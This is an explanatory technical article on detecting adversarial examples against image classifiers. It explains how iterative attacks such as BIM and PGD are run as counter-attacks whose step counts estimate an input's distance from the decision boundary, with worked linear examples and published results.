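# Measuring an input's distance from the decision boundary with iterative attacks, and using it to detect adversarial examples

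## Decision boundaries, iterative attacks and the task of detection

Adversarial example detection is the task of deciding whether someone has altered an input to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Some detectors change the input a little at a time until the classifier's answer changes, then use the effort this took to estimate how close the input was to the decision boundary, the point where the classifier switches answers. The method is borrowed from attackers, who use the same small steps to produce adversarial examples. Most of the work concerns images. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), researchers have studied both making and detecting adversarial examples most extensively in that domain.

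### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier, usually a neural network, turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, as Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the technical manual of an open-source library of attacks and defences.

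Suppose a classifier's logits for a photograph are 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox". The classifier answers "cat", with a probability of about 80%, and the margin, the gap between the top two logits, is 1.5. If small changes to the pixels lower the "cat" logit to 3.4 and raise the "dog" logit to 3.4, the margin is zero. The altered photograph is then on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, and another small change in the same direction would change the answer to "dog".

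The margin is measured in units of score, so by itself it is a poor guide to distance in pixels. Multiplying every logit of a network by ten makes all its margins ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. Two norms are commonly used to measure distance by the size of a change to the input. The L∞ norm (also "max norm") is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of +0.03, −0.04 and 0 to three pixels has an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of 0.05.

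The L2 and L∞ sizes of a change to a real image can differ widely. Each image in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.28. Shifting one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 size but an L∞ size 28 times as large. A boundary distance, the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class, is therefore meaningful only when the norm is stated.

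Finding that smallest change exactly is hard. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) judged verification methods with mathematical guarantees too slow and too limited in scale for large networks. Attacks take less computation and can be used instead, because a successful attack finds a change that crosses the boundary, though a smaller one may exist.

### From one gradient step to many

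An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the way small changes add up in a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the n weights have average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. At ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, a 784-pixel digit gains about 0.8. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 numbers, gains about 150, although each number still moves by only 0.01. Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because its increases and decreases cancel on average.

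Neural networks are not linear, but over a short distance a linear approximation often serves. To get one, the attacker needs the loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the network's probability for class y shrinks (usually minus the logarithm of that probability). The gradient of the loss lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and takes a single step:

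x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, this is the most damaging change of its L∞ size. For deep networks it is not guaranteed to be the most damaging, but it is still effective. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM is of little use for measuring an input's distance from the decision boundary. It takes a single step of fixed length, however near the boundary is, so there are no iterations to count. Zhao and colleagues measured its running time and found it about the same on adversarial examples as on benign inputs, meaning inputs that no attacker has altered.

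Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, cut the single step into many. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the input itself, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

where "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the valid range. Three settings govern the attack:

- The step size α is the amount by which each pixel moves per iteration. Kurakin and colleagues used 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
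- The box radius ε is the furthest that any pixel may end up from where it started. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 120 has to stay between 112 and 128.
- The iteration cap is the number of steps after which the attack gives up or simply ends. Kurakin and colleagues set it to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25 × ε, which comes to 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose the rule by rough judgement, to let the attack reach the edge of the box at a bearable cost.

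An attack can move a pixel by at most the step size α times the number of steps. Five steps of size 1 therefore cannot reach the edge of a box of radius 8, and the cap on the number of steps, rather than the radius, limits the perturbation.

BIM's advantage over FGSM is that it recomputes the gradient at every step, so its path can bend as the network's response changes. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM for ε below 48, with finer changes that left the picture intact. They also warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. This matters more for measuring distance than for attacking, because if BIM reaches its cap without a change of class, the boundary may be far away or the path may have missed a nearby stretch of it.

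There is one more choice hidden in the formula, the class y. An attacker usually knows the true class of the picture and pushes away from it. A detector does not know the true class, so it has to push away from whatever class the network currently predicts, which is also the default for untargeted attacks in the library that Nicolae and colleagues describe. (A targeted attack pulls the input towards one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any.)

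BIM closely resembles projected gradient descent (PGD), and papers often use the names loosely. PGD is a standard method of constrained optimisation that takes a step and then moves to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that repeated FGSM is "essentially" this procedure applied to the network's loss. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list projection in place of clipping as a difference between the two attacks, but for an L∞ box, clipping also gives the nearest permitted point. The remaining difference is that PGD usually begins at a random point in the box. Mądry and colleagues restarted it many times from different points to explore the loss around each image. The library of Nicolae and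 colleagues accordingly implements BIM as PGD with the L∞ norm and no random start.

BIM's fixed start is convenient for measurement because, on a network without random components, the attack follows the same path from the same input every time. A random start may put the first point closer to the boundary than the input is, or already across it, so the number of steps varies from run to run.

PGD has become the more common name in robustness testing, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, records the "steps-to-failure" of each PGD run, which is the first iteration at which the predicted label differs from the true one. Durgule uses this count to compare networks, while detectors use the same kind of count to screen inputs.

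### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that run on

This kind of detection involves two attacks. An attacker uses the primary attack to make the adversarial example. The detector runs the counter-attack on every incoming input, adversarial or not, to measure its distance from the decision boundary. Both attacks may be BIM, with different settings.

The primary attack's stopping rule determines how far past the decision boundary its output lies. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) used two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM-A stops at the first iteration that produces a misclassification, so its output lies just past the boundary. BIM-B runs for a fixed number of iterations, well beyond the average number needed to cross the boundary. Both reduced the networks' accuracy to 0.57% or less on all three image collections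 tested, but BIM-B made much larger changes to the images. The mean L2 size of the change was 2.62 for BIM-A and 5.37 for BIM-B on MNIST, 0.48 and 2.14 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 0.83 and 6.56 on SVHN (photographed house numbers).

Papers use the name "BIM" for different versions of the attack. Kurakin and colleagues ran theirs for a set number of steps, while *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes BIM as stopping at the iteration that changes the class. Tuna and colleagues used the version that continues after the class changes, and said that attackers mostly prefer it because it makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

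Other attacks control the same choice with a parameter. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that meets a stated goal, has a confidence parameter κ. The attack succeeds only when the wrong class leads every other class by at least κ logits. A tie is enough at κ = 0, while κ = 5 requires a lead of at least 5 logits.

Whether an attack stops just after crossing the decision boundary or keeps going can reverse a detection signal. Feinman and colleagues used the network's uncertainty as one feature, measuring it by switching off random units and recording how much the output varied over 50 runs. On CIFAR-10, 83.4% of the BIM-A examples had higher uncertainty than their originals, compared with 4.0% of the BIM-B examples. A rule that treats high uncertainty as suspicious would catch many inputs near the boundary and miss those deep inside the wrong class. Uncertainty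 is a different feature from boundary distance, but distance depends even more directly on where the primary attack stopped.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector must decide whether a single input is benign or adversarial without a clean copy to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. They also assume that the detector's owner has benign inputs and can run any published attack, but does not know how the attacker makes adversarial examples.

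The detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for one version of their detector using only benign inputs. They ran a counter-attack on 1,000 benign inputs, computed the mean and standard deviation of the number of iterations needed to change the class, and flagged any input whose count fell more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. If the counts for benign inputs are normally distributed, this flags the lowest tenth of them. For example, with a mean of 60 iterations and a standard deviation of 20, the detector would flag any input that changes class in 34 iterations or fewer.

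The detector would then flag a tenth of all benign inputs. These false alarms are called false positives, and the fraction of benign inputs flagged is the false positive rate. A rate of 10% is high when attacks are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial and the detector catches every one, it also flags about 999 benign inputs, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

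Because the threshold is a matter of choice, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random benign one. Suppose three benign inputs need 30, 42 and 55 steps, three adversarial ones need 8, 12 and 35, and fewer steps means more suspicious. The detector orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, all but the pair of 35 and 30, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score separates the groups, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed.

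A detector's AUROC is specific to the primary attack it is tested against. Feinman and colleagues' detector, which combined uncertainty with a second feature, reached an AUROC of 0.81 against BIM-A and 0.95 against BIM-B on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the order reversed, with 0.97 against BIM-A and 0.82 against BIM-B.

All of these tests use fixed attacks, which the researcher picks from the literature and runs without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack is a primary attack designed with knowledge of the detector, to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score looking normal. Full knowledge of the classifier does not by itself make an attack adaptive, and neither does a larger κ or a longer run of BIM, unless the attacker chose it with the detector in mind. The field's history is a reason to weigh the two kinds of test very differently. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that Carlini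 and Wagner's attack defeated defensive distillation, once a leading defence, within a year, and that other researchers showed how to bypass a whole group of defences shortly after a major 2018 conference had accepted them.

### Attacking the input again

The detector runs its own attack on each incoming input and records how hard it is to change the predicted class. Zhao and colleagues gave two reasons why this counter-attack should separate adversarial examples from benign inputs. Training lowers the loss on each example over many passes, which tends to leave benign inputs at some distance from the decision boundary. Most attackers want a change too small to notice, so their adversarial examples end up barely across the boundary. A counter-attack on an adversarial example should therefore need only a few steps to change the predicted class, often back to the class of the original picture,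 while one on a benign input should need many. The detector can measure the difficulty by the number of iterations or by the size of the change, which is the feature the first detectors of this kind used.

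## How BIM reaches the boundary, and what its step count measures

If the basic iterative method (BIM) stops as soon as the predicted class changes, a single run gives both measures of difficulty, the number of iterations and the size of the change to the input. Versions of BIM that run for a fixed number of steps, such as the one in Kim's *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of ready-made attacks, have to be modified to check the predicted class after every step.

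### The measuring algorithm

The detector starts with an input x, a step size α, a box radius ε and an iteration cap K. It then does the following:

1. Run the classifier on x and record the predicted class c. Set x₀ = x and k = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J(xₖ, c) with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every pixel to within ε of its value in x, and to the valid range. Call the result xₖ₊₁ and increase k by one.
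5. Run the classifier on xₖ. If the predicted class is no longer c, stop and return the step count k and the final perturbation xₖ − x.
6. If k has reached K, stop and report that the input did not cross. Otherwise go back to 2.

Zhao and colleagues used BIM in this form as one of their counter-attacks. They counted iterations rather than seconds because running time varies with the state of the computer. The same stopping rule works for other attacks. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) uses Carlini and Wagner's attack as the counter-attack and stops it at the first iteration that changes the class, with a cap of 2,048 iterations on a two-class toy problem.

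The box in 4 stays centred on the original input. Calling a library's attack repeatedly, one step at a time, would instead centre a new box on the latest point at each call, so ε would no longer limit the total change.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a closely related count in adversarial training, where developers train a network on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. Its method gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. It approximates each image's distance by the number of PGD steps needed for a misclassification, multiplied by α. The attack runs for all K steps even after the class changes, and the counter rises at every step that starts from a correctly classified point. The total can therefore exceed the number of steps to the first crossing if the path crosses the boundary and comes back.

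### Why the label is the predicted class

That training method uses the true label, which a detector does not have. The true label would also give the wrong measurement for an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the network answers "dog". If BIM used the label "cat", the step count would be zero because the network already gives a different answer, and any further step would raise the loss for "cat" and push the picture deeper into the wrong class. Using the label "dog" instead makes each step lower the probability of "dog" and move the picture back towards the boundary that the attacker crossed.

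The boundary distance depends on the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point in the same way. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes an untargeted attack as one that reaches any class other than the correct one, but its formula only requires the prediction to change. These two conditions are the same when an attacker starts from a correctly classified picture, but they differ for a detector because some of its inputs are already misclassified.

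### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the step count follows from algebra. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel. The classifier outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The score is the difference between the two logits, so the margin m is |s(x)|.

Suppose the classifier answers A, so that s(x) = m. The gradient of the loss for A is a negative multiple of w at every point, so BIM moves pixel i by −α·sign(wᵢ) at every step. Each step changes the score by

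w · (−α·sign(w)) = −α(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = −α‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same identity to work out the worst-case loss of logistic regression under attack. After k steps the score is m − kα‖w‖₁, so it reaches zero when kα = m/‖w‖₁.

No other change of the same L∞ size does better. If no pixel moves by more than d, pixel i can change the score by at most d|wᵢ|, and all the pixels together can change it by at most d‖w‖₁. Reaching the boundary therefore requires d to be at least m/‖w‖₁. This gives

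L∞ distance = m/‖w‖₁

step count = m/(α‖w‖₁), rounded up

The DeepFool method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues uses the same distance formula when it works in the L∞ norm.

For example, let w = (3, −1, 2) and b = −1.16, and let the input be three pixels with values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The score is 0.54 and the L1 norm of w is 6, so the L∞ distance is 0.54/6 = 0.09. With α = 0.02, each step lowers the score by 0.12:

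| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.54 | A |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | A |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 | A |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | A |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 | A |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.06 | B |

The class changes at the fifth step. Multiplying the step count by α gives 0.10, slightly more than the true distance of 0.09. An input that started at the step 4 values, with a margin of 0.06 and a distance of 0.01, would cross the boundary in one step.

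If the distance is an exact multiple of α, the last step lands on the boundary, and the count depends on how the classifier breaks ties. DeepFool has the same problem because it often converges to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

### Step size and resolution

In the linear case the reading exceeds the true distance by at most one step, so α sets the resolution of the measurement. With the weights above, the two inputs at distances 0.09 and 0.01 give these results:

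| α | Steps at distance 0.09 | Reading | Steps at distance 0.01 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 0.120 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.004 | 23 | 0.092 | 3 | 0.012 |

At α = 0.1, the step count is the same for both inputs, although one is nine times as far from the boundary as the other. At α = 0.004, both estimated distances are within 0.002 of the true values, but the farther input needs 23 gradient computations instead of the one it needs at α = 0.1.

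The same α is coarser for a large image than for a small one, because each step lowers the score by α‖w‖₁ and the L1 norm sums over all the pixels. In the earlier example of a linear score, a change of 0.01 per pixel moved the score by about 0.8 for a digit and 150 for a colour photograph. With α = 0.01 and a margin of 1.5, the digit crosses the boundary in two steps and the photograph in one. The photograph would still cross in one step if its margin were 100.

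Zhao and colleagues' figures show this loss of resolution. With the same untuned attack settings, BIM needed on average 16 queries to the network for adversarial examples and 148 for benign inputs on MNIST, 14 and 65 on CIFAR-10, and 1 and 4 on ImageNet. The ImageNet averages still differ, but almost every adversarial photograph crossed the boundary at the first step, so the count cannot rank them by distance. Zhao and colleagues noted that some other attacks change a large image by less at each step than BIM does, which makes their counts finer.

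A counter-attack can use steps smaller than one brightness level because the detector runs it in memory on decimal numbers and never has to save the image. An attacker who saves the result as an ordinary image file cannot change a pixel by less than 1/255 of the range, since the file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Kim's library can also return adversarial images as integers, which would lose the finest changes, so the detector has to keep the output in decimal form.

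### What the box and the cap cut off

BIM can't measure distances greater than ε, because of the box, or greater than αK, because of the cap on steps. If an input is farther from the boundary than the smaller of these limits, the run gives only a lower bound on its distance.

In the worked example, the distance is 0.09. With ε = 0.05, every pixel reaches the edge of its box at the third step, where the score is 0.54 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.24, and further steps change nothing. With ε = 0.2 but a cap of three steps, the run ends at a score of 0.18. The first run shows that the distance is more than 0.05 and the second that it is more than 0.06, but neither distinguishes an input at 0.09 from one at 0.9. These lower limits are certain for a linear classifier but only presumed for a neural network, because another path might have crossed the boundary within the same range.

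A low cap on the number of steps allows few possible results. Kim's sample settings for BIM are a step of 1/255, a box of 4/255 and four steps. If the attack stopped at the first change of class, these settings could produce only five results: one, two, three or four steps, or no crossing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) criticised step counts for this reason in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. Using the common cap of 10 on CIFAR-10, they found that most images with a count of 10 were safe from attack, but some were vulnerable.

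Zhao and colleagues raised their cap from the library's default of 10 to 500 to get a clearer difference between adversarial and benign inputs. The increase seems to have been necessary because even adversarial examples needed more than 10 queries on average on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A cap of 10 would have given many inputs in both groups the same count. A detector that only compares the count with a threshold can stop earlier than 500. As Zhao and colleagues noted, adversarial examples tend to cross the boundary early, so the detector can treat any input that reaches a suitable cap as benign.

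Clipping can also make the final perturbation smaller than the step count times α. With ε = 0.095, the example still crosses the boundary at the fifth step, but clipping shortens that step from 0.02 to 0.015. The count times α is 0.10, while the final perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.095, which is closer to the true distance of 0.09.

The valid pixel range can increase the number of steps BIM needs, because a completely black pixel cannot get darker. Suppose the three pixels are 0.70, 0.40 and 0, which also give a score of 0.54. BIM cannot lower the third pixel below zero, so only the weights 3 and −1 contribute, and each step lowers the score by 0.08. The input needs seven steps instead of five, and its distance within the valid range is 0.54/4 = 0.135. This matters for MNIST, whose images Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary. Nearly every pixel is close to one end of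 its range and can move freely in only one direction.

### The L2 norm

BIM's sign step is the best one for the L∞ norm, but not for the L2 norm. In the worked example, moving every pixel by 0.09 reaches the boundary, and the L2 size of that change is 0.09 × √3 = 0.156. The shortest straight line to the boundary runs along w and has length m/‖w‖₂ = 0.54/√(3² + 1² + 2²) = 0.144, so the sign step overstates the L2 distance by 8%. The shortest L2 change moves the first pixel by 0.116, the second by 0.039 and the third by 0.077, so its L∞ size is 0.116, compared with 0.09 for the sign step.

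The overstatement is small here because the three weights are similar in size. In general, the L2 size of the sign step at the boundary is √n·‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times the true L2 distance, where n is the number of pixels. This factor is 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value, and it approaches √n (28 for a 784-pixel digit) when one pixel's weight is far larger than all the others combined.

An L2 version of BIM avoids the problem by stepping along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α. In the example, with α = 0.02, it needs eight steps (0.144/0.02 = 7.2, rounded up). L2 and L∞ step counts are therefore on different scales. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues' L2 version needed an average of 38 queries for adversarial examples and 352 for benign inputs, more than twice as many in each group as the L∞ version.

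### Any other class or a chosen one

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the distance to each boundary and took the smallest. For a linear classifier and the L∞ norm, the distance to the boundary with class j is the difference between the logits of the predicted class and class j, divided by the L1 norm of the difference between their weights.

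The nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. The photograph in the earlier example has logits of 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox". If the L1 norms of the weight differences are 30 for cat and dog and 100 for cat and fox, the dog boundary is at a distance of 1.5/30 = 0.05 and the fox boundary is at 3.8/100 = 0.038. Fox has a much lower score than dog, but its boundary is nearer because each step closes more of the gap between its logit and cat's.

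An untargeted run moves the input away from "cat" without targeting a particular class. Its gradient is a sum of the directions towards the other classes, each weighted by that class's current probability. In this example "dog" has a probability of about 18% and "fox" less than 2%, so the dog direction has ten times the weight. The run therefore tends to move towards the dog boundary and can return a reading above 0.038.

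A targeted run lowers the loss for a chosen class t:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, t)))

If the run continues until the network predicts t, it measures the distance to that class, which cannot be less than the distance to the nearest boundary. The detector could make one targeted run for each other class and keep the smallest result. That would take nine runs for ten classes and 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes.

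Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted version of BIM that aims at the class with the lowest predicted probability, because they wanted more striking mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Nicolae and colleagues describe this targeting as part of the original BIM, but Kurakin and colleagues present the targeted and untargeted versions as separate methods. Only the untargeted version suits a search for the nearest boundary.

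Zhao and colleagues compared the choices of class on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest class-changing perturbation from gradients sampled around the input. The table gives the average estimates for benign inputs and for adversarial examples made with BIM:

| Class aimed at | MNIST, benign | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, benign | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
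|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other | 3.56 | 0.026 | 0.385 | 0.033 |
| Second most probable | 3.67 | 0.026 | 0.414 | 0.038 |
| Fifth most probable | 3.83 | 0.158 | 0.466 | 0.097 |
| Least probable | 3.84 | 0.165 | 0.483 | 0.109 |

Aiming at the least probable class, instead of accepting any class other than the current one, raises the estimate for benign inputs by 8% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. For adversarial examples, the estimate becomes more than six times as large on MNIST and more than three times on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the second most probable class of an adversarial example is often the class of the original picture, whose boundary is close by. An attack aimed at a distant class misses that boundary, which removes much of the difference between the estimates for benign and adversarial inputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore used untargeted counter-attacks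 wherever the attack allowed it, and otherwise aimed at the second most probable class.

CLEVER itself was too slow to use as the detector. On a single graphics card, the untargeted estimate took about 450 seconds for each MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so BIM's path can turn. Suppose that near some input the margin depends on two pixels as

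margin = 0.26 − 2u + v − 20uv

where u and v are the changes to the pixels. At the start, raising u and lowering v both reduce the margin. Once u exceeds 0.05, the last term outweighs the third, and raising v reduces the margin instead. With α = 0.02, BIM takes this path:

| Step | u | v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.152 |
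| 4 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.056 |

The second pixel falls for three steps and then rises for four. No single step in the starting direction, as in FGSM, would cross this boundary, however long the step, because the margin along that line falls only to about 0.15 and then rises again.

The turn lets BIM cross the boundary, but also makes the reading too large. The smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary raises both pixels by 0.092, while BIM's reading is 0.14. The error is more than two steps, whereas for a linear classifier it is never more than one. The size of a successful run's final perturbation is always an upper bound on the distance. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks only to get such upper bounds. Its method needs many attacks, so it uses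 fast ones and makes up for their lower accuracy by staying at short distances. Misleading gradients can also keep BIM from ever crossing a boundary within its reach.

DeepFool instead handles curvature by treating the classifier as linear around the current point at each iteration and moving the whole estimated distance to the boundary. An input far from a nearly flat boundary may need only one or two iterations, so DeepFool's iteration count is a poor measure of distance. BIM's count works as a measure because its steps have a fixed length.

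On a curved boundary, each BIM step lowers the margin by roughly α times the L1 norm of the margin's gradient at that point. The step count is therefore about the input's margin divided by the product of α and the average norm along the path. For a linear classifier with two classes, the norm is the same everywhere, so the count gives no information beyond the margin, which can be computed more precisely by running the classifier once. The attack is worth the extra computation only when the norm differs between inputs, as it does in a neural network.

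Wang and colleagues recommended replacing the step count with a margin, defined as the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class. This margin varies continuously and does not depend on an attack's path. Among training images, they found that those with the same step count had widely scattered margins, while those with counts of 7 and 9 had similar margins. They took this as evidence that the count is unstable. But even a perfect measurement of distance should show some scatter, because two inputs with the same margin can be at different distances from the boundary if the margin falls faster for one than for the other.

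Zhao and colleagues found that the count can follow the margin closely. They made adversarial examples from 100 MNIST images with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which let them set the margin through the confidence parameter κ, and recorded how many iterations it then took to change the class again. The average was 1.0 at κ = 0, 10.4 at κ = 2, 20.3 at κ = 4, 31.3 at κ = 6 and 42.6 at κ = 8. The count rose by about five steps per logit, which is nearly the straight line that the linear formula predicts. The CLEVER estimate of distance also rose with κ, but only from 0.11 at κ = 2 to 0.17 at κ = 8, while the count quadrupled.

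## How far the estimate can miss the true distance

Determining whether the step count or the CLEVER estimate followed the true boundary distance more closely requires exact distances, which are feasible to compute for small networks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) computed them for about 4,500 images and compared them with the distances that BIM and other attacks found.

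### Upper and lower bounds

Any successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If BIM crosses the boundary with an L∞ change of 0.14, the true distance could be 0.14 or 0.05, but not 0.2. The smallest of several upper bounds is also an upper bound, so a detector can run several attacks and keep the smallest distance.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on the distance by proving that no change up to a certain size alters the class. MIPVerify, the program that Marro and Lombardi used, works on ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Once the on or off state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear. MIPVerify treats these states as yes-or-no variables in an optimisation problem and rules out combinations of them. This raises the lower bound until it equals the size of the smallest change found to alter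 the class, which is then the exact distance. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ combinations of states. A solver can discard most of them in bulk, but the worst-case running time grows so quickly with the number of units that exact distances are practical only for small networks.

An attack that crosses the decision boundary within ε of an input proves that the boundary is that close, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is farther away. A verified lower bound above ε proves that the boundary is farther than ε, while a smaller lower bound is inconclusive. Marro and Lombardi describe this as attacks having no false positives and lower-bound methods having no false negatives. These terms refer only to distance, so a detector that treats closeness as suspicious still raises a false alarm on a benign image that is close to the boundary.

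### Gradients that vanish or mislead

BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one, but a zero gradient doesn't move it at all. The gradient can be zero when the network's output is saturated, meaning the predicted class has a probability of almost one. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the other class's probability, which is about e⁻ᵐ at a margin of m logits. A margin of 12 gives 6 × 10⁻⁶, which BIM can still use. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the margin to 120 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁵². Single-precision arithmetic, a common format for neural networks, rounds such a number to zero. BIM then stays at its starting point until it reaches the cap, and the detector records the input as far from the boundary.

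*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports this problem in ordinary networks. When training continued well past the lowest test loss, points away from the boundary increasingly had vanishingly small gradients, many of which were computed as zero. FGSM was much less effective at those points.

Some defences hide the gradient on purpose. Defensive distillation does this by inflating the logits, as in the example above. Rounding the pixels before classification makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, even if the designer only wanted to compress the image. Both raise BIM's distance estimate without moving the boundary. One remedy is to follow the gradient of the difference between two logits, which doesn't shrink as the probabilities saturate. Another is to run an attack that needs no gradients. If that attack finds a much closer crossing than BIM did,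 BIM's estimate is too high.

Even with accurate gradients, an attack can end at a boundary that isn't the nearest one. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, an attack that ends at the dog boundary instead of the nearer fox boundary overestimates the distance by about 30%.

### Runs that cycle

A fixed step size can make BIM cycle through the same points. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel has changed by 0.005, and α is 0.02. From a change of −0.005, BIM steps past the peak to 0.015, and the next step takes the pixel back to −0.005. If every other pixel stays at the edge of its allowed range, the image alternates between two points. BIM is deterministic, so once it returns to a point it has visited, further steps can't reach any new ones.

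Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used this fact to end runs early in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Their version of PGD starts from the input itself, so it is BIM with a check for a change of class after every step. It also stores a short numerical fingerprint of each point and stops when one recurs. They tested it on 12 networks trained to resist attacks, using images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). The step size was a quarter of the box radius ε, and each run lasted at most 1,000 iterations.

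Most images that changed class did so within a few iterations. The median was three iterations for eleven of the twelve networks and two for the other, and the means ranged from 2.95 to 7.96. An undefended ResNet-50 image classifier also had a median of three. But Doldo and colleagues observed that some images need thousands of iterations. Among the images that never changed class, the median run lasted between 33 iterations and the full 1,000, depending on the network. Stopping at the first repeated point cut the total number of iterations by 2% to 96% and gave exactly the same robustness figures as the full runs.

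In these long runs, the step count can also overstate the distance. With a step size α of ε/4, a pixel can reach the edge of its box in four steps. An image that crosses the boundary after 400 steps is still within ε of it, although multiplying the count by α gives 100ε. After the fourth step, the count reflects how much the path turned inside the box.

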